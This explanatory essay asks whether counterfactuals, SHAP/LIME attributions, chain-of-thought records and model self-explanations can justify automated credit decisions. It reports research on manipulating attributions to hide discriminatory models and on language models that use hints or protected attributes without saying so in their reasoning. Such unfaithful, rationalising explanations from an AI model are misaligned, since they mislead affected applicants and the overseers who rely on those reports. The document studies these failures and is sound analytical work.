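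Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference output, and which treat each feature separately when the features don't interact. SHAP meets both conditions. If the class of models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any value of a feature's contribution, some model in the class has both. So no one can reliably infer from an attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score, and in the worst case any rule for doing so is no better than guessing.

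A worst-case theorem might not matter much for the models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions predicted what happened when a feature changed. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, so Ana's lender is an unusually favourable case for SHAP.

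More recent work is less pessimistic about what attributions could do under the right conditions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself reveals. They study decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP is uninformative if the tree can be any size, but informative if the recipient knows that the series of questions is short. For complex models, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. The attribution's usefulness to an applicant would then depend on this information, which the lender would have to supply and somebody would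 have to check.

### Disagreement between methods

A lender that tries several attribution methods will often get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

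They then compared six methods on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on those data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset, which has twenty features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. But LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of images almost identically.

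In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. LIME measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, so it would rank Ana's features by their weights, with years first, then debt, then income. SHAP measures how far each feature moved Ana's score from the average, and with all applicants as the reference, it puts income ahead of debt. Both rankings are correct, and a developer who knows the difference can use both, but an applicant usually sees one list and can't tell what it measures.

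*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that feature attribution methods agree, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. That would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. It would also give developers another way to influence what applicants hear.

### Choosing and faking explanations

A lender can give Ana an explanation that is technically correct but chosen to suit the lender. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes how a company can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun one that involves chance until it gets an explanation it likes. The company might do this to avoid legal liability, promote its own beliefs or make more money. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair. A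 lender can similarly choose among many true counterfactuals, but an attribution looks more complete because it appears to account for the whole score.

Companies can also build the model itself to deceive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) took models that decided purely by race in two crime datasets and purely by gender in German credit data, and altered them so that they did not discriminate on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. LIME then ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the crime datasets and for 91% of those in the credit data. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, ranking the harmless feature first in 84% of the COMPAS cases, all of the cases in the other crime dataset and 85% of the credit cases. The models altered to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the original biased models on only 75% to 91% of real test cases.

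Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations persuade people who know the subject. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed either the model or one of three explanations of it to 41 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model would have trusted it enough to deploy it, as would 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The share was 70% among those whose explanation left those features out, and 88% when the explanation also included features that the students considered relevant, such as past failures to appear in court. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

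The groups were small, about ten each, and the explanations were rules summarising the whole model, not attributions for one defendant. Still, the differences are very large. Each explanation also reproduced more than 97% of the model's decisions. An explanation can therefore match nearly all of a model's decisions while listing different features from those the model uses, because other features can stand in for race. This makes matching outputs weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

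### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that problems like these make post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes, where the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. A complicated model has no uniquely true reason for its decision, so the company can choose among many plausible explanations, and an outside examiner can't show that its choice was wrong. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model itself instead. Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods are useful when everyone shares a goal, as when developers look for faults in their own model.

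The claim about opposed interests is most convincing for discrimination, where a truthful explanation might expose the lender to a lawsuit. It is less convincing for Ana's debt, because the lender wants to make good loans and loses a customer when it uses a false figure. The lender may still prefer not to spend staff time on complaints or admit that its files are unreliable. Bordt and colleagues add that people have a reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to keep dealing with the recipient, who would trust them less after a false explanation. A rejected applicant who receives one automated letter has no such relationship with the lender.

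The claim that there is no uniquely true reason applies to how the 13 or 9 points are divided between Ana's features. Even though her lender's formula is completely known, there is no single correct way to divide them. But some facts about her case don't depend on the choice of reference. The formula used a debt of 12 and would have approved her with a debt of 8, and disputes about errors can rest on facts like these. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to simple models, which is right if the lender discloses the formula. If the lender publishes only the contributions, it can still choose the main reason, even with a very simple model.

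There is good evidence that companies have a lot of freedom over the explanations they give. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on the same diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A company could justify using either model by its accuracy, so an examiner would struggle to show that the company had picked one for its explanations. The researchers also trained a model that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

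Testing the model directly is better for an examiner who can do it. An examiner looking for discrimination could run the model on records they chose and compare results across groups. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model interactively, only one trusted it. But Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling explanations useless once someone can query the model. An examiner's own attributions might suggest what to test, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. Ana, who can't query the model, might still learn from a truthful attribution that the lender had counted too much debt.

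### Detection, fixed rules and simpler models

One response is to look for manipulation. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so an auditor could run both and investigate any differences. But honest explanations also differ often, so a mismatch is little more than a reason to look further. Bordt and colleagues think reviewing the code could in principle reveal some deliberate attacks. Neither check would catch a lender that leaves its model unchanged and compares Ana with whichever group makes her debt look unimportant.

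As with counterfactuals, a regulator could prevent that by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group in advance. The lender could still choose between equally accurate models, and the regulator would have to decide which comparison matters. A comparison with all applicants would still point Ana to her time in the job. Comparing her record with a corrected version would isolate the error, because debt would contribute −4 and everything else 0. But a lender that had the corrected record could find the mistake without an attribution.

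In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She argues that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be equal to the model and could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

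Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on data with meaningful features, such as income and debt. She reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Simple models also leave less room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data.

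According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed banning opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless the organisation can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. How much accuracy this would sacrifice depends on the task. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that complex models typically perform better, as do Goethals and colleagues, but Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque one. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist, since it is difficult to charge per use for a model that consists of, for example, three published rules.

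For consumer credit, where the data are mostly familiar figures in a table, Rudin's proposal seems better than giving Ana an attribution from an opaque model. The lender would still have refused her, but she could check the calculation if the lender disclosed the formula and the figures it had recorded for her. This doesn't settle whether a LIME or SHAP chart would be useful evidence in a dispute.

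### Why a feature should count

Suppose Ana's attribution is faithful and a regulator chose the reference group. She learns that her short time in her job lowered her score by 6 points compared with the average applicant, but not why a short time in a job should count against anyone. The lender might have evidence that people who change jobs often are more likely to default, but the attribution doesn't include it. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions, not an account of how the system reached them.

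An attribution also gives the next applicant little to hold the lender to, because it depends partly on the other applicants. Ana's −6 would become zero under the same formula if the average time in a job among applicants fell from five years to two.

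## Does a chain-of-thought record say why the model decided?

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and decides. Before refusing her, the model writes that a debt of €12,000 is high for an income of €30,000, and that two years is a short time in a job. The lender stores this text as a chain-of-thought record. The record looks much more like a loan officer's reasons than a counterfactual or a chart of contributions does, because the model wrote it in ordinary words and before the decision. It would also be useful to Ana, since it contains the false figure.

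The order matters because language models write in small units called tokens, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, which an attribution calculated after the refusal can't do. Many researchers go further and treat the reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

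However, Ana's application is still part of the model's input when it writes its decision, so her name or the tone of her covering letter can affect the result directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions them. The reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision, or discuss things that had no influence. Researchers have developed separate tests for these two faults.

### Influences the text leaves out

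Researchers usually test for omissions by adding something to a question that influences the answer, then checking whether it appears in the written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased questions towards a particular answer, for example by adding a suggestion from a supposed expert. These additions systematically changed the models' answers but weren't mentioned in the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

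Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size barely predicted it.

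These models write their reasoning in one block of text and their answer to the user in another. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched each block for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer text. They appeared only in the answer text in 0.5% of cases, and in neither block in 11.8%.

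| What the hint told the model | Reasoning openly relied on the hint | Hint words in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 62.7% |

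The hint with the lowest rate of disclosed use is also the one most likely to appear in a lender's files. If Ana's file shows that the lender refused her last year, a model might repeat the refusal but cite her debt and job as the reasons.

The gap between reasoning and answer matters even more for an applicant, because a letter to her would normally draw on the answer. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, used hint words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. Young suggests that training may cause this gap, since rewarding a model only for its final answers does little to keep the two texts consistent.

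The percentages depend heavily on the counting method. A second procedure in *Lie to Me*, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of models, put open acknowledgment at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of that difference probably arises because mentioning a professor is not the same as relying on one. The word search in the companion study is cruder still. It counts common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in a long reasoning text than in a short answer, so the true gap between the two may be smaller. Young also got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, partly because the new hints were more explicit. But even the word search, the most generous count, found no acknowledgment in either text in nearly 12% of cases.

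### The same test on loans and jobs

A professor's opinion in an exam question is an artificial influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that arise in ordinary applications. They had a language model suggest attributes that might matter, then write two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. They compared the decisions and, when they differed, checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute. They reported an unmentioned influence if the effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decisions differed.

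Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its stated reason for the refusal was a high debt-to-income ratio, and its stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

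A reason is supposed to commit the decision-maker to treating similar cases the same way, but here the same ratio was decisive against only one of the two applicants. Either text would look sensible on its own, and each applicant sees only one. Both are rationalisations because they omit the sentence that changed the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and found unmentioned influences in all of them. Five models favoured women in hiring, and five did so in lending. Two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Every significant unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every one of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. These effects run opposite to historical discrimination, but an applicant disadvantaged by an unmentioned influence has the same problem whichever group it favours.

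These effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so the attribute made no difference for most applicants. A single record can't show which applicants it affected. The altered applications may also have differed in more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate attributes to reduce that risk.

They were lenient to the models in one respect, counting an attribute as mentioned even if the reasoning raised it and then dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan decisions described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such comments can help an applicant who suspects discrimination, because they show that the model picked up the attribute. But they aren't evidence that the attribute had no effect. Only comparing decisions with and without the attribute can test that.

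Models can also give reasons that have no basis in the application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,373 pairs made from real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Both versions in a pair had the same applicant and finances, but one gave figures for a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other for a mostly white one with a similar relative income. Four small open models each gave a decision, then reasons from a list of nine standard codes. The codes are not chain-of-thought, because they came after the decision, but they are closer to what a rejected applicant would receive.

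Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they carried a white neighbourhood's figures. A model adapted for finance often gave credit history as a reason, although the applications contained no credit information, and in 7 of 15 comparisons it did so more often for the minority version. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it chose "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions.

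When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, the average gap in denials fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the model began to cite credit history more often for the minority versions. A lender's system might behave differently, because the models were small, the applications lacked data that real lenders use, and most of the models had been trained on a different prompt format.

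An applicant can at least challenge an invented reason. If a lender refuses her because of a credit history it doesn't have, she can ask to see that history, and the lender would have nothing to show her. She has nothing to dispute if the stated reason is "Other", or if the model's chain of thought discusses her debt sensibly but omits that her religion affected the decision.

### Text that has no effect on the answer

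Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, investigated what determines whether a reasoning step affects a model's answer. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. They classed the error as having spread if the model then reached a wrong answer; if it still reached the right one, the altered step had not determined the result.

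| Task given to Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy without changes | Share of altered texts that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Questions from academic subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps influenced the model's answers more on tasks it found harder. The maths problems and the other tasks were altered in different ways, so Jia and Mu also ran matched comparisons. Changes to numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate for school maths. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In a third model, trained to check its own reasoning, errors spread less overall and the difference between tasks was smaller.

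A correct answer after an altered step doesn't prove that the original text was useless. The model may have detected the mistake and worked around it without comment. Jia and Mu tried to separate this silent bypassing from explicit correction, but the share they classed as bypassing ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave the sorting model. The share of wrong answers is much more reliable, but it supports only the limited conclusion that, on easy tasks, these models could reach the right answer even when the preceding reasoning was wrong.

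A lender that asks a model to justify its steps more fully might get a longer record that is hardly any better as evidence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a small test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on a simple task, judging whether each of 100 texts was positive or negative. The instructions told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the measured necessity of the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

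### Finding the steps that mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without inserting mistakes. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, had it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same after the next step. The difference between the two results is the step's "advantage":

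A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The state s is the question plus the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the model adds a. The step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so a step with an advantage of zero doesn't change the probability of reaching the original answer.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, first in setting up the problem and later in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important on the page, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer. It led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

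Steps like the second one were rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only 1.8% of steps qualified when its longer "thinking" mode was off. With that mode on, the model solved more problems, mainly because more of its responses were likely to reach the right answer from the first step onward. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61%.

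Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Without special training, the best of them scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training helped, but unevenly. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right. The researchers suggest that consequential steps may be easier to find when the answer is wrong partly because the step is often the last one, where the model that wrote the text simply states an answer.

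The test closest to judgments about people used Scruples, a collection of everyday disputes. It covered 100 examples in which a community largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model gave that answer in 95% of cases, up from 37% without it, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. The hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

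A step with no advantage can still be true and relevant. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model may be certain to solve a logic problem from any point in its reasoning. Each step then has an advantage of zero, although the solution may depend on all of them.

Suppose Ana's lender restarts its model 50 times from her application alone and gets 48 refusals, then restarts it another 50 times after the sentence about her debt and gets 49. The sentence raised the probability of refusal from 96% to 98%, so its advantage is tiny. Now suppose the lender corrects the debt in the application to €8,000, and only 5 of 50 runs end in refusal. The debt was then decisive, and the sentence correctly cited it, even though writing the sentence barely changed the probability of refusal.

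The second experiment is the useful one for Ana because it changes the application instead of the reasoning, and so tests whether the wrong figure led to her refusal. The lender would have to run it several times, because a language model can give different results for the same application. A lender could also abuse this variation by running the model again when it disliked a record and keeping a refusal with more convenient reasons, much as it could choose between attributions.

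### Incomplete text can still be informative

Some researchers think these tests have led people to distrust chain-of-thought too much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful, and that the hint test rests on a false assumption that everything in a model's internal computation can be written out as a neat sequence of steps. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the experiment by Turpin and colleagues rules out a simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and asks why anyone would have expected a language model to work that way.

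An incomplete chain-of-thought record can still be useful, because it can include some of the real influences on a decision even if it misses others. People's accounts of their own decisions have the same fault. How much an omission matters depends on what the affected person wants to challenge. A record that gives Ana's debt as €12,000 is useful to her even if it leaves out the effect of her writing style, but the applicant in the religion example needs the part that is missing.

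METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found conditions in which omissions are rare. It studied whether an automated check could detect that a model had used clues to answer questions it couldn't otherwise have answered. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information to reveal that it had used the clue. Detection didn't require a complete or accurate account of the computation, because the model had to write down some of the work in order to do it.

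This fits the results of Jia and Mu, whose models depended more on their written steps when the task was hard. It also helps explain the poor results with hints. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing out any steps, so the professor's influence need not appear in the text. A foreign-sounding name or an informal tone can presumably influence a model in the same way. If so, written reasoning is a better guide to how a model handled a complicated calculation than to whether it was prejudiced.

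### Routine decisions

Many decisions about people are closer to the easy end of this range. Ana's application contains three figures, and a current model can weigh them without writing anything down. None of these researchers measured the effect of individual steps in loan or benefit decisions, so such decisions may depend on written reasoning more than their simplicity suggests. But on this evidence a lender has little reason to assume so, especially when the model nearly always reaches the same result from the application alone.

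Sometimes a model produces no reasoning to store. OpenAI tells developers that its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks. Its guide lists classification as a common use for turning reasoning off, although GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept that setting. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that Claude models can skip reasoning when a request is simple. A lender could therefore have detailed records for its difficult cases and only a decision for the rest.

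The records should be more informative when a case requires the model to work through evidence. For example, an official might use a model to assess a disability claim with years of conflicting medical reports. The model would probably have to compare dates and diagnoses in writing, and the claimant could look for any report it misread. But the model is also more likely to be wrong in these cases. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the written steps had the most influence on the task where the model answered only 57.9% of questions correctly.

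Even a faithful record may not justify a decision. The text about Ana contains reasons to refuse her, which an attribution does not, and she can dispute them as she would a person's argument, for example by saying that two years in a job isn't short for someone her age. But the model might have written the same sentence without any evidence for it, and the sentence doesn't bind the lender unless somebody there adopts it.

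### Summaries instead of the original text

All these tests require access to the reasoning text, but the companies behind the leading closed models no longer provide it. Anthropic gives developers at most a summary written by a different model. For its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get even the summary only if they request it. OpenAI also leaves its models' reasoning tokens out of the responses it sends developers.

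A summary of a chain of thought loses the main advantage that the original seemed to have over other explanations. The deciding model wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning could influence the answer. A second model writes the summary from the finished reasoning, and the deciding model never receives it, so the summary can't have influenced the answer. It is a post-hoc explanation of a text that may itself have left out what mattered to the decision.

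Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning and that it withholds the original to prevent misuse. The summaries may well be accurate, but the details that matter to a rejected applicant may differ from those that matter to a developer improving a prompt. For example, "The applicant's debt is high relative to her income" would accurately summarize the reasoning about Ana but omit the only number she needs.

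Even if the lender stored everything it received, it couldn't recover that number, because its copy of the reasoning behind Ana's refusal would be encrypted. Anthropic sends developers the full text in this form so that its own servers can decrypt it when the conversation continues. If the lender ran an open model on its own computers instead, it could keep the complete, readable text and show it to Ana.

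## Can an AI system answer follow-up questions about its own decision?

Ana can learn from a refusal letter that two years is a short time in a job, but she can't ask it why that matters, or whether it helps that she is about to start a better-paid job. Counterfactuals, attributions and stored reasoning have the same limit. A language model can reply to whatever she types, for as long as she keeps asking.

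The lender could put Ana's follow-up questions to the language model that refused her. It could instead have a separate model explain the refusal, which it would have to do if a scoring formula had made the decision. Or it could have a model argue that the refusal was correct, without claiming to report what caused it.

The deciding model answers Ana's question by reading her file, the decision and the question as text, then writing a new reply. This differs from asking the loan officer who handled the file, though it sounds like the closest equivalent. The model uses the same weights that produced the refusal, which may give it some advantage over an outside observer. But ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing accurately how it decided.

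### Checking an answer by prediction

Suppose the model has refused Ana and she asks what would have changed the decision. Its reply amounts to a prediction about an altered file. The lender can make the alteration, submit the file in a new conversation so that the earlier refusal can't influence the result, and compare the outcome with the reply. Over repeated runs, the results might look like this:

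| The model's reply: "I would have approved you with..." | Refusals in 50 runs of the altered file | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| a debt of €11,000 | 46 | False: she could repay €1,000 and still be refused |
| a debt of €9,000 | 9 | Mostly true, and close to her real file |
| no debt and an income of €80,000 | 0 | True, but almost any lender would approve that applicant |

The lender can also use this check to answer Ana directly. If she asks about her new job, it can enter the new salary and zero years in the job, then run the decision again instead of asking the model to predict the result. The model's own account is more useful when there are too many altered files to run. Rerunning the decision can't answer her other question, why a short time in a job should matter.

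### How often the answers are right

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on files much like Ana's. Seven language models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each file had only two to four features, so the researchers could test every possible combination and find the smallest change that would have altered each decision.

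When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the decision, the models usually named one that worked, succeeding on average 97% of the time on the income files. But the changes were often far too large. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the average success rate on the income files fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

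Inconsistent decisions don't explain these failures. For one model, 91% of failed answers failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, since o3 made no mistakes when asked which of several files was closest to the original. In a sample of another model's written reasoning, the model treated the task as a question about an external classifier and never tried to predict its own decision. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

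Those models are now old, and larger models do better on some versions of the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify short texts and then edit each text to reverse their own classification. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the models had to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits were smaller and more often changed the words that people considered important, but they reversed the decision less often. A lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred these less accurate ones.

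### Explanations that help someone predict

An explanation can also be useful without naming an exact threshold. If the model tells Ana that it gave most weight to her debt, she should be better able to guess how it would treat other applicants. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Other language models, acting as observers, saw a decision on one case and predicted the decision on the other, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured

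gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the explanation has removed 30% of their errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20). The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide, since they wouldn't otherwise help observers predict the next case.

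However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it violated that principle by steering into the men. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases. Applicants who want to dispute a lender's values may therefore get less reliable answers than those who want to know which numbers affected the decision.

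Human readers may benefit less than these results suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. The study was small and used an old model, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is worrying because a convincing reply could persuade Ana not to appeal without helping her understand the decision.

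### Does a model know more about itself?

The lender's model may explain its refusal only slightly better than another model could. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for instance) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain, so an outside model's explanation was about nine-tenths as useful. Most of the value seems to come from general knowledge about how such cases are judged, though the outside models were explaining answers they had also given, which is easier than explaining a decision they would not have made.

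Other tests of self-knowledge give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, into a model's processing, and the model could sometimes report the concept. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can access their own internal states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

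The experiment closest to credit scoring is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, but the training examples showed only the choices. The researchers then used GPT-4o's new choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guesswork can't explain this, because the correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without the training.

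Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices that the researchers had not trained the model to make. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. So Ana might be able to learn from a lender's model, with fair accuracy, that debt counts heavily in its decisions. But she would not learn from that general statement that the model had used the wrong figure in her case.

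### Training models to match their descriptions

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models describe themselves badly because developers usually grade one answer at a time. A model can get full marks for both its behaviour and a sensible description of that behaviour, even if the two disagree. They propose grading the answers together, with a score that rises when the description fits what the model does on other inputs.

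In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for consistency between how it describes its behaviour and how it behaves. In one conversation, the model described how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech. In another, it responded to a request of that type. A panel of AI judges scored how well the two matched, and training then adjusted the description, the behaviour or both. To test the results, a different model used the descriptions to write new requests that Llama ought to refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training that adjusted only the descriptions. It still complied with 99% of the requests that its descriptions implied it would accept.

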